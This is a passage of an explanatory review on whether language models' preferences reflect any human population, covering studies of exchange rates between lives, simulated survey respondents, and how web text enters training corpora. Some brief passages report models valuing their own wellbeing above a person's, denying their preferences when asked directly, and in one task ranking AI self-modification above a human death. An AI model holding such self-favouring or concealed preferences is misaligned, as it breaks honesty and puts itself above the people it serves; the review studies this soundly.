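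For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the fitted curves implied that about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist life. Lives in the United States ranked below those in China, which ranked below those in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the same model outright may produce a denial of any such preference. GPT-4o's preferences also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

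These rates are hard to reconcile with the view that a model mirrors whoever wrote the most text, since Americans wrote a large part of it and one would expect them to value American lives at least as highly as others. But Mazeika and colleagues never asked people to choose between the same pairs. They compared models' political preferences with those of politicians simulated by another model, and in a later retraining experiment they used the votes of simulated citizens. The claim that no population holds GPT-4o's rates is therefore an inference from how extreme the rates look. The inference is reasonable for the ten-to-one rates but weaker for parts of the ranking, since someone who gives priority to the poor might value a life in Pakistan above one in the United States, though this wouldn't explain Japan's position. The value that GPT-4o put on its own wellbeing has no direct human counterpart.

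More capable models also have more similar preferences, as measured by their fitted utilities, even when they come from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this. If so, the shared preferences come from text that people wrote, even if none of those people would recognise them.

### The same ranking in seven languages

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the choices they gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They fitted a separate utility scale for each language. For both models, the scales correlated strongly across all seven languages.

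If a model expressed the preferences of the people who speak the language of the question, its ranking should change with the language wherever speakers of different languages disagree. A nearly constant ranking suggests that the model applies one set of preferences in every language. This fits the finding by Durmus and colleagues that translating survey questions did not move their model's answers towards those of countries where the language is spoken.

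However, switching language could considerably change the value a model assigns to particular lives even if its utilities across hundreds of varied outcomes remain strongly correlated. Suppose that the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and that switching language moves one outcome in ten up or down by 1, at random. The utilities in the two languages would still correlate at about 0.95. On a curve with a equal to 1, moving a group up by 1 multiplies its exchange rate by about 2.7.

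People who speak different languages would also agree on much of such a list, because almost everyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. To interpret the model's correlation, one would need the same figure for people. If Arabic and Korean speakers' rankings correlated at 0.6, a much higher figure for the model would be good evidence that it doesn't reflect each group's preferences. The model's result would be very weak evidence either way if the speakers' rankings correlated at 0.95.

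The Moral Machine, an online platform, supplies roughly the kind of human answers needed to test this view. Visitors see 13 random dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, and their answers vary from country to country. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) put such dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The study estimated how much each feature of the potential victims changed their chance of being spared, then measured how far each model's full set of effects was from the human set. The human set reflected worldwide preferences, and a worldwide average may not match any country. A model could therefore be far from the average but close to one country, or close to the average but far from every country.

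Comparing preferences by language is more informative. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) started from the hypothesis that a model's moral preferences resemble those of the people who speak the prompt's language, since the model learned from text in that language. The study called a model consistent if it had the same preference in every language. A consistent model cannot match the speakers of two languages where they disagree. If the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found also holds where speakers disagree, the hypothesis is wrong for GPT-4o.

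### Simulated Americans who like everything

Researchers have compared models' musical tastes directly with people's. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 2012 US survey of arts participation in which 9,249 people said whether they liked each of 17 genres. They turned each respondent into a persona with seven characteristics, including age, race, sex, education and income, then told a model that it was this person and that the year was 2012. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for each persona, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents.

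The simulated respondents liked far more music genres than real respondents did. Real respondents liked an average of 24% of the 17 genres, compared with 46% for those simulated by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 and 40% for those simulated by Claude. The gap was largest for folk music, which 19% of real respondents and 82% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents liked. However, GPT-4.1 underestimated the popularity of reggae and opera.

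The models' preferences are hard to explain as the taste of one over-represented group. If that group were rich, educated White Americans, the models should have simulated them most accurately. Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch between each person's set of liked genres and the simulated set. With other characteristics held constant, the mismatch was larger for White people and for people with higher incomes or more schooling. It was also larger for women, which is the only one of these results that fits the usual expectation. All of these differences were small, and together the characteristics explained only 6% of the variation in the mismatch.

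The simulation also got the links between tastes wrong. For each of the 136 pairs of genres, Ma and colleagues measured how closely liking one was associated with liking the other, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The average was similar for real and simulated respondents (0.264 and 0.247), but the strong links were between different genres, and the two sets of values correlated at only 0.06. The value for blues and classic rock was 0.40 among real respondents and 0.04 in the simulation, while for hip-hop and bluegrass it was 0.07 among real respondents and 0.61 in the simulation.

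Cramér's V doesn't show the direction of an association, so the last figure could mean that simulated hip-hop fans either like bluegrass or avoid it. Avoidance seems more likely, given how strongly the models tied both genres to race. The low value for blues and classic rock is partly a result of arithmetic. Among GPT-4.1's simulated respondents, 74% liked blues and 96% liked classic rock. With those shares, Cramér's V can't exceed about 0.34 even if every blues fan likes classic rock, and the human value is 0.40. Getting the shares wrong can therefore weaken an association without any further error, but it can't explain the figure for hip-hop and bluegrass.

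Ma and colleagues conclude that the models preserved very little of the known relationship between taste and social position. But many of the errors are exaggerated or invented relationships rather than missing ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how much being White or being a woman changed the chance of liking a genre, with other characteristics held constant. Each simulated figure is Ma and colleagues' estimate for real people plus the bias they estimated.

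| Characteristic and genre | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White, folk | +9.9 | +48.3 |
| White, hip-hop | −11.0 | −43.0 |
| White, pop | +7.5 | −16.5 |
| Woman, Broadway musicals | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Woman, country | +5.4 | +0.8 |

Only the last row shows a link that nearly disappeared. In the other rows, the models widened a real difference or, for pop, reversed it. Income barely predicted a liking for classical music or jazz among real respondents but clearly did in the simulation, as in the older hierarchy of highbrow and lowbrow taste. The simulated Americans differ from the real ones in their levels of liking and in these links, and they resemble a set of stereotypes more than any group of listeners. Because each prompt described a person, the finding concerns how the models portray Americans, and the models' own answers without a persona could differ.

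### Answers that vary too little

Stereotyping exaggerates the differences between groups, but in other studies the models made people and countries too similar. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues gave four models the circumstances and attitudes of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries, and asked how satisfied each person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10. They then estimated how much each country's satisfaction differed from that of the United States after adjusting for these characteristics.

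In the survey, these differences ran from −2.1 to +1.0. In the models' predictions, most fell between −0.5 and +0.5. The models predicted that people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru would be no more satisfied than comparable Americans, or even less satisfied, although the survey found them more satisfied. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe came out only a little below average. The predictions were therefore near the middle of the range of human data, but no real set of countries differs so little from one another. The range would be just as narrow if the reference point were Germany instead of the United States, so it doesn't show that the models treated everyone as American.

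The models also overestimated how closely education and democracy go with a satisfied life, and underestimated how closely income and feeling free to choose do. Their errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which gives some support to the view that models are more accurate about over-represented groups. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the results for musical taste, although those compared groups within one rich country.

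Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 respondents. All six models still underestimated the spread of human satisfaction within income groups, by 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by between 53% and 60% for the other five, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

But part of this shortfall comes from the task. Powdthavee asked each model for the answer that the person would most likely give, and recorded one answer per person. People with identical profiles differ in how satisfied they are, and a single best guess can't reflect those differences. If a profile accounted for a quarter of the variation in satisfaction, perfectly calibrated best guesses would have a standard deviation √0.25 times the human one, or half as large. Ordinary regression, fitted to the survey answers themselves,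 also produced too little spread. The narrow distributions found by Santurkar and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because the researchers recorded the probability of every option and did not ask for a guess about an individual.

Models may also represent more of the variation in human answers than their single answers show. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that asking models for standard deviations and for the proportion of people giving each response recovered the range of human answers better than common prompting methods did. A researcher testing whether a model can represent disagreement should therefore ask it how people's answers vary.

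Powdthavee's main result is that a model can get the spread of answers wrong without getting the links wrong, and vice versa. Poorer people differ more from one another in life satisfaction than richer people do. Among human respondents, the standard deviation in the lowest of ten income groups was about 45% above the average for all groups, and in the seventh it was 15% below. Claude Sonnet 5's average standard deviation was much smaller, but relative to that average, the figures for the same groups were 58% above and 17% below. All six models showed the same broad pattern, although none reproduced it exactly. In a follow-up with 2,000 respondents, Claude's pattern hardly changed when Powdthavee deleted income from the profiles, so the model must have drawn it from the other characteristics.

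This result counts against any general claim that models break the links found among people. The profiles may explain much of the contrast with musical taste. Powdthavee gave the models around 40 facts and opinions about each person, while Ma and colleagues gave them seven characteristics, which left more room for the models to rely on stereotypes. The two studies also covered different subjects, and nobody has separated the effect of the subject from that of the profile.

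### Whether the pattern survives a change of task

A model can have a pattern of its own only if its answers form a pattern. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models did not behave like people in a simple scenario and that their responses were inconsistent and idiosyncratic. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured in models stayed stable under new wordings, new option labels, translation and pages of unrelated computer code, but none of these checks changed what the model was supposed to be doing.

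In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the writing task. They told five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that the work required a choice between two options. A neutral version contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. They made more than 1.2 million choices, all in English.

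Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on six points, such as which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. They compared the models' choices between every pair of tasks and found significant differences in 37% of the comparisons. The rate was also 37% for Llama-3.3-70B, the model they used for the controls. Rewording its prompt produced significant differences in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of its sampling did so in 5%. Relative to its own average, every model ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script and Global North countries higher under the neutral prompt. An audit that uses only a neutral prompt will therefore tend to find more favouritism towards rich countries than the same model shows elsewhere.

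The other experiment rebuilt the utility scale with 50 outcomes, covering human lives, money, animals, world events, and the power and survival of AI systems. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. When Trhlik and colleagues ranked only the outcomes about human life, the average correlation dropped to 0.88, and the least similar pair of tasks averaged 0.71. World events such as nuclear war were the most stable. The high correlation over the whole list obscured changes among the contested items, and the seven-language result has the same weakness.

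Exchange rates varied more across the five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This factor can't be applied directly to GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, because Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues worked out which numbers of lives were equally good. Division also exaggerates small changes when the divisor is near zero, which may be why a few pairs shifted more than thirtyfold. The median is less affected. If a factor of about 2.5 did apply, a ten-to-one rate could fall to four to one in another task, which is a large change but still far from equality.

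Trhlik and colleagues argue that researchers should treat preferences as belonging to a model in a context. Their evidence is convincing for exact rates, but some of the pattern remains. A ranking that correlates at 0.96 across five tasks is a stable property of a model, if one claims only the broad order. Their results limit how far Mazeika and colleagues' findings generalise, and they undermine the idea that a model places one fixed value on a life.

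These shifts between tasks do not show that the model matches any population. The mixture formula predicts that writing a Reddit post should move the model's choices toward the views of people who write on Reddit, and choices in the Reddit task did differ most from those in the other tasks. But Trhlik and colleagues compared the tasks with one another and not with Reddit users, so the prediction remains untested. Some of the shifts are also hard to trace to any group of writers. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

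## Whose text enters the corpus

The mixture formula takes each group's share of the text as given. That share depends on several steps between a person and a training set, and different people drop out at each step.

Suppose a tailor named Meena in Surat, India, thinks a married son should live with his parents. If she tells her sister this in Gujarati, she leaves no text for a model to learn from. If she types it in a family chat, it stays on a private platform. To enter a corpus, her sentence usually has to appear on an open page, such as her shop's website. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, has to find that page. Language-detection software then has to recognise the Gujarati, the page has to pass filters meant to remove poor text, and the developers have to give pages like hers some weight in the final mix. Meena may never find out that her sentence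 was used. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people whose web text ends up in training data are unaware of it.

The amount of text that a group contributes is then roughly a product:

people × share online × open text per person online × share crawled × share recognised × share kept × times used

The last term accounts for the fact that developers can repeat some sources and use only part of others. Only differences between groups matter, so a filter that removes half of everybody's text changes no group's weight. But the differences multiply, so a group whose value is half another's for each of the six terms after "people" has 1/64 as much text per person.

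### Who writes the open web

Atari and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half the world was offline, and those people contribute almost no text directly. Among people online, a few can write most of the text. In a hypothetical forum, 90 members each post one comment and 10 members each post 81, so the 10 heavy users write 90% of the comments. If 80% of the heavy users support some policy and 30% of the others do, support is 35% among the members but 75% in the comments. All 100 members could share a language, nationality and income, so balancing the corpus by country would not correct this.

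Data on real websites give only a partial idea of the concentration, because they are grouped by domain rather than by writer. Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan, supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ranked the domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 scan by the number of links pointing to them. The top 1% held about 29% of the pages with at least 500 characters of text. This is less concentrated than the invented forum, but a newspaper's domain holds the work of many writers, and a small site may hold the work of one very productive blogger.

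Many of the writers are organisations. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million mostly English-language websites from Common Crawl whose owners described themselves on a page of the site. About 7.7 million belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. Among the individuals who named a role, such as "teacher" or "mother", more than half had one in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. The World Values Survey interviews individuals, not organisations, and people with such roles don't make up a large part of its samples. A corpus would therefore differ from a survey of the same country even if everyone there were online.

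### Languages in the crawl

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 35.9% of pages in the August 2026 scan contained only English, 25.0% contained English and another language, and 37.3% contained no English. The rest had no language label. English's share is therefore 36%, or 61% counting the mixed pages. By common estimates, around 1.5 billion people, about 18% of humanity, speak English as a first or second language, so English's share of pages is two to three times its speakers' share of the world's population.

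For smaller languages, the gap between share of web pages and share of speakers is much wider. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026), an automatically generated report, takes page shares from Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 scan and speaker numbers for some languages from Wikipedia. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8% of humanity, but only 0.0127% of the pages, so its share of pages is about 1/63 of its share of people. Amharic has about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046% of the pages, which makes its ratio about 1/93. The 1.7 billion in the title is much less reliable, because Keenable's software found a sourced speaker number for only 7 of the 122 languages below the 0.1% threshold.

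Part of the gap may come from language detection. Common Crawl labels pages with a program that can identify 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. Gujarati is one of the 160 and has its own script, so the program is unlikely to mistake much of it for another language, but it may well miss Gujarati typed in Latin letters.

Common Crawl has tried to widen its coverage. Vaughan (2025), one of its engineers, reported that 67 contributors had helped add over 4,700 addresses of non-English pages to the list from which the crawler starts. The crawler can reach many more pages from a single address. Still, the share of pages with no English rose only slightly, from 35.8% in January 2019 to 37.3% in August 2026.

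A language's share of the corpus also doesn't show how much its speakers wrote, because people write in more than one language. India was the third most common country among the websites in *AboutMe*, after the United States and Britain, even though all of those sites had passed a test for English. Some of Meena's neighbours are therefore in the corpus because they write in English. They are probably richer and better educated than she is, so their writing increases the representation of Indians but not of Indian tailors.

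### Why estimates of English on the web disagree

Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ widely. In W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026), 49.7% of the websites whose language W3Techs knows use English. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives English 20.08% of web pages and Chinese 19.04%. OBDILCI argues in *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) that earlier methods favoured English because they ignored multilingual sites.

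W3Techs counts websites, while OBDILCI counts pages in every language that a site offers. W3Techs would count a hotel's site in English and six other languages as one website that uses English. In OBDILCI's count, English would account for one seventh of the site if every version had the same number of pages.

This explains why the two sources disagree about popular sites. W3Techs puts English at 47.8% of the top million sites, and OBDILCI puts it at 21.77% of the pages in its own list of the million most visited. According to OBDILCI, about a third of those sites are multilingual and offer seven languages on average, so the whole list averages about three language versions per site. If the versions are equally long, 21.77% of the pages corresponds to an English version on about 65% of the sites (0.2177 × 3). By this estimate, English is available on more of the popular sites than W3Techs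 reports, even though OBDILCI's percentage is lower.

The same calculation fails for the web as a whole. OBDILCI estimates 1.6 versions per site there, so English's 20.08% of pages would mean an English version on only 32% of sites, well below W3Techs' half. The two sources must also count different sets of sites as the web. The choice of sites can change a language's share greatly. Chinese has 19.04% of OBDILCI's whole web but 2.77% of its most visited sites. OBDILCI attributes such differences to traffic and to a European bias in the rankings it uses to list those sites. Its table also mixes measured and estimated figures, so 20% is not a simple count.

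According to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English rose from 51.2% of websites in January 2018 to 63.6% in January 2022, then fell to 49.3% by January 2025. Over the same period, German fell from about 6% to 2.0% and then returned to 5.6%. German websites are very unlikely to have lost two thirds of their share and regained it so quickly. It seems more likely that W3Techs changed which sites it covered or how it labelled them.

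Neither organisation measures mixture weights, which are shares of words. A model learns from the text that the crawler saved and the developers kept, and a long English article makes up more of that text than a short Spanish product page. But OBDILCI's figures are a reason to doubt that asking a model questions in another population's language will elicit that population's preferences. On OBDILCI's list of popular sites, multilingual sites account for nearly four fifths of all language versions (0.337 × 7 out of about 3). Some of these sites, such as Wikipedia, have separate writers for each language. Many others presumably translate the same text, so part of what a model learns in Polish may be what a foreign company wanted to tell its Polish customers.

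### What quality filters remove

Raw web text is full of menus, spam and lists of keywords, so developers filter it. One common filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, starts from a collection the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and pages Reddit users linked to. A simple statistical model learns to tell this collection from random web text and scores new pages by how closely they resemble the collection.

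For *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues rebuilt four filters of this kind. They added a filter that measures how predictable a page is to a language model trained on Wikipedia, a set of fixed rules about features such as length and repetition, and four programs that detect English. They ran these ten filters on a random page from each website and compared the results with how the sites' owners described themselves.

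The fixed rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, and the other filters also tended to give individuals' pages better scores. The researchers had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay editors, but organisations' pages were shorter, more repetitive and contained more non-words.

The filters treated regions differently. The fixed rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Part of this difference reflects topic, because many of the East Asian sites sold industrial equipment. But the English detectors gave Asian pages lower scores even when Lucy and colleagues held topic and length constant. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detectors misclassified names of people, places and products as foreign text.

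The effect on a model's answers can be small. Suppose two regions start with equal amounts of text, and support for some policy is 80% in the first and 20% in the second. After the rules remove 26% of the first region's text and 31% of the second's, the regions hold 51.7% and 48.3% of what is left, which moves the predicted answer by about 1 percentage point. One of the English detectors removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones, but it removed only about 5% of all pages in that test, so most pages from both regions survived.

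Strict filters have a much larger effect. Lucy and colleagues also simulated keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of pages. With a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit, 32% of news and media pages survived, over three times the average. If news sites began with 5% of the pages, they would end with 16%. Among game developers' pages, 43% survived. A filter trained on Wikipedia favoured composers and sopranos. When that filter removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, it removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the average. Quality filters therefore select partly by subject, and text by people who write about the favoured subjects makes up more of the corpus.

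The effect of wealth is harder to assess. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its pages' scores, and only a small one between an occupation's prestige and its scores. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) had earlier run a GPT-3-style quality filter on American high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues, the filter tended to rate papers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as higher in quality. Both results can be right, because school newspapers are all the same kind of publication, which makes differences between areas easier to see, while a comparison of countries through their English-language websites leaves out most of the poor people in each country.

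### African American Language in the corpora

A group can also be present in a corpus mainly through other people's imitations of it. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 openly available corpora for AAL with a classifier that estimates from a text's wording how likely it is to be AAL.

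The classifier identified African American Language (AAL) in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, 0.007% in the original RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. These shares are far below the Black share of the US population, which is more than one in ten, but they don't measure how much of the text Black Americans wrote, because most people who speak AAL also write mainstream English, and the classifier cannot recognise them when they do.

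Most of the text that the classifier labelled AAL was also not AAL. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts from C4, a widely used corpus, and found recognisable AAL features in 44.7% of those that the classifier had given a probability of being AAL between 0.5 and 0.6. Among those above 0.9, the share was only 23.0%, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts with AAL features in the standard version of C4, the readers judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. They thought most of these seemed not to be written by humans, and others came from forum users or from companies imitating the style on social media. Together, the two results suggest that very roughly a fifth of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled AAL would be AAL written by someone who speaks it.

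Part of the remaining text is lyrics. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop songs. People don't answer questions about family or work the way they write songs, even when the songs are authentic. If a researcher asks a model how a Black American would answer and the model draws on this text, its answer may reflect performers and marketers more than the people the researcher is asking about. Deas and colleagues did not test models, so this is an inference.

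Filters account for some of the shortage. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. This removed 37% of the AAL documents, compared with about 8% of all documents, based on counts from Deas and colleagues. Of 16 newer filters, 13 were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream English. However, 11 of the 16 gave transcripts of everyday AAL conversation better scores than lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. In the product above, most of the loss happens before filtering, because people express most of what they think in speech rather than in writing.

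### Pages written by machines

Some of the text in new corpora comes from language models, not from any human population. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026 and looked for text that a language model had written or edited. Because detectors can mistake human text for machine text and vice versa, the researchers corrected their counts using error rates estimated from texts of known origin and from pages saved before 2022, when machine text was rare.

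In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained such text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was 32.8% on pages with only English and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was about 6% on American government and university domains and 29.5% on .com domains, and it was lowest on the most heavily linked sites.

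English therefore has a smaller lead in human writing than in pages overall. Dropping all pages with machine text lowers the share of English-only pages from 36% to about 32%. That overcorrects somewhat, because it also drops pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, which may still express the person's opinions.

In the mixture formula, machine text is one more source with its own weight and its own share of yes answers. Adding it changes the result because assistants lean in ways that people don't, rather than reproducing the human frequencies. If 50% of human text and 90% of machine text support some view, and machine text makes up 24% of the words, then about 60% of the blend supports it. The real weight should be lower than 24%, because a page counts toward that figure even when only part of its text came from a model.

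Training on machine-generated text can give later models preferences that match no human population. It can't explain the preferences of the early OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues studied, because almost no web pages contained such text when those models were trained.

### From skewed text to skewed answers

This evidence shows that corpora are skewed, but not that the skew causes a model's preferences. Researchers can test that by changing the text and seeing whether the model's answers change. The experiments by Chu and colleagues on news coverage and by Liu and colleagues on group shares come close to this test, and in both, the answers varied with whose text the model learned from. However, both experiments changed only a small amount of text at the end of training. In a full pretraining corpus, one group's text is one influence among many, and the model may treat the group's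 opinions as something that only its members say.

Qi and colleagues found no link between a country's internet users and how well GPT-3.5 matches that country. This is only weak evidence against the explanation based on skew in the corpus, because much of the text online never enters a corpus.

Skew in the corpus also cannot explain every preference. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, but Durmus and colleagues' model assigned it only 1.35%. If Americans wrote just a tenth of the corpus, their text reflected their poll answers, and everybody else's text always favoured democracy, the economy's share would still be 4.1%. No plausible mix of nationalities produces 1.35%, so something else must have pushed this answer to the extreme.

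Translating questions into Turkish did not move the same model's answers towards Turkish opinion, even though a question in Turkish should also give Turkish writers more weight. One possible reason is that web text in a language only loosely represents the people who speak it, since some of it is translated from other languages and many speakers write in English. A model can also apply what it learned from the much larger amount of English text when it answers in Turkish. Translated questions cannot separate these explanations, because both predict answers that still differ from local opinion.

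### Separating skew from other causes

For a single question, one can split the gap between a model and a population into three parts. Let P be the share of the population that says yes, W the share among the people who wrote the corpus, weighted by how much each wrote, T the share in the text itself, and M the model's answer. Then

M − P = (W − P) + (T − W) + (M − T)

The first part is skew in who writes. The second arises because people don't always write what they would tell an interviewer, and the third comes from training and from the wording of the question. If P is 35%, W is 65%, T is 70% and M is 90%, skew accounts for 30 of the 55 points between P and M. The parts can also have opposite signs, so a model may match a population even though its corpus is badly skewed.

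Researchers can measure P with surveys and M with probes, and they could estimate T for an open corpus by sampling passages that take a side. W is the hardest to measure because it requires asking the writers. Researchers could start with the websites in *AboutMe*, whose owners describe themselves and often give contact details. A survey of a few thousand of these owners, weighted by the amount of text on their sites, would provide information about the first part of the gap that analysing the text alone cannot. It would still miss organisations, which have no single opinion to report, and anyone who writes only on other people's sites.

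Researchers could test this more directly by pretraining several models from scratch on corpora of equal size that differ only in whose text they contain. For instance, the share of Moroccan rather than British writing could rise from 10% to 90% across the models, while the language, kinds of writing and dates stay the same. If skew is the main cause, the base models' answers should move across most of the distance between Moroccan and British opinion. If they barely move, or move equally far whatever the writers' opinions, the mix of writers explains little. Post-training all the models in the same way and repeating the probe would show how much of the difference remains in the resulting assistants. Researchers can't run this test on the commercial models behind most of the published results, because the developers don't release the corpora or the weights they gave to each source.

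## What the text was written for

Suppose developers balanced a corpus so that every adult alive contributed the same number of words. The writers' opinions would then match the population's, and W − P, the part of the gap that comes from skew in who writes, would be zero. T − W, the gap between the opinions in the text and those of its writers, would remain. People usually write to pass on news, sell a flat, entertain a reader or win an argument rather than to record their opinions, and each purpose affects which opinions they express.

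### Leaving the obvious unsaid

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time". A program that treated these counts as the frequency of events would estimate that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between the world and written descriptions of it.

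How often people write about something can differ from how often it happens, for two reasons. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs. People also prefer to write about what interests them. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 4.3 million car crashes in 2006, but plane crashes are mentioned about a third as often as car crashes in one collection of web text.

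Gordon and Van Durme were writing about facts, but attitudes that everyone shares give people equally little reason to write. If those who would answer yes to a question write about it r times as often as those who would answer no, then

odds of yes in the text = r × odds of yes among the writers

In an invented town, 95% of people think that adults should look after their elderly parents and 5% disagree, which makes the odds 19 to 1. The dissenters have more to explain, so each of them writes about it ten times as often as someone in the majority. The odds in the town's writing are then 1.9 to 1, or about 66% in favour, so the question looks much more disputed there than it would in a survey.

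Text can reveal beliefs that its writers don't state. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" presupposes that they normally sleep every day. Similarly, someone who writes "I'm 35 and still not married" takes for granted that others expect marriage by that age. A model could learn the norm from many such hints even if hardly anyone states it. Researchers therefore need to test whether models follow what people believe or what they write.

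### A test with colours

Colours are easier to use for such a test than attitudes, because researchers disagree about how to measure what people really think. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked online workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They turned the ratings into shares, so that orange received about 80% of the total for a carrot. They then counted how often each colour word came directly before each object's name in Wikipedia and in Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned books. They also had 14 versions of three language models from around 2019 (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) complete sentences such as "Most bananas are [blank]".

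"Green banana" is more than four times as common in Google Books as "yellow banana". Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, since readers assume it. The table groups the objects by how many typical colours they have. Its last two columns give the average rank correlation between the models' colours and those from the workers or the books, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Objects | Number | Mentions in books that name a colour | Models and people | Models and books |
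|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour (carrot) | 198 | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Two to four (apple) | 208 | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour (car) | 115 | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The models followed the books more closely than people. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour word in the books was right 43.9% of the time, and the best model 42.9%. Paik and colleagues also conclude that the models did worst on these objects, but the difference between 0.40 and 0.43 is small compared with the variation between objects. The third column has stronger evidence that writers leave the obvious unsaid.

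Models that had also learned from pictures did better. Paik and colleagues trained small networks on 311 of the objects to predict colours from several models' internal representations, then tested the networks on other objects. Predictions from CLIP, which learned from captioned images, had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the result partly reversed in much larger ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 named the right colour for 82.3% of the single-colour objects and the largest PaLM for 80.8%. Both models' answers correlated more strongly with people's judgments than with the books.

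Without the examples, however, the largest PaLM's answers for these objects correlated at 0.66 with the books and 0.42 with people. GPT-3's correlations were 0.62 and 0.51. Cultural probes usually don't include worked examples, so these results are more relevant for a base model. For an assistant, post-training may have the same effect as the examples.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues also suggest that large models may have learned typical colours from longer passages, which a count of neighbouring words misses. Some passages also state which attitudes are typical, such as newspaper reports of polls. But a sentence reporting that most Egyptians hold some view should help a model most with questions about Egyptians, and should do less to make it favour that view in its own answers.

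People who learn about something only from language can pick up the same gaps. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that blind people's beliefs about animals' colours are consistent with the inadequate information about colour in what sighted people say.

### The same writers with different instructions

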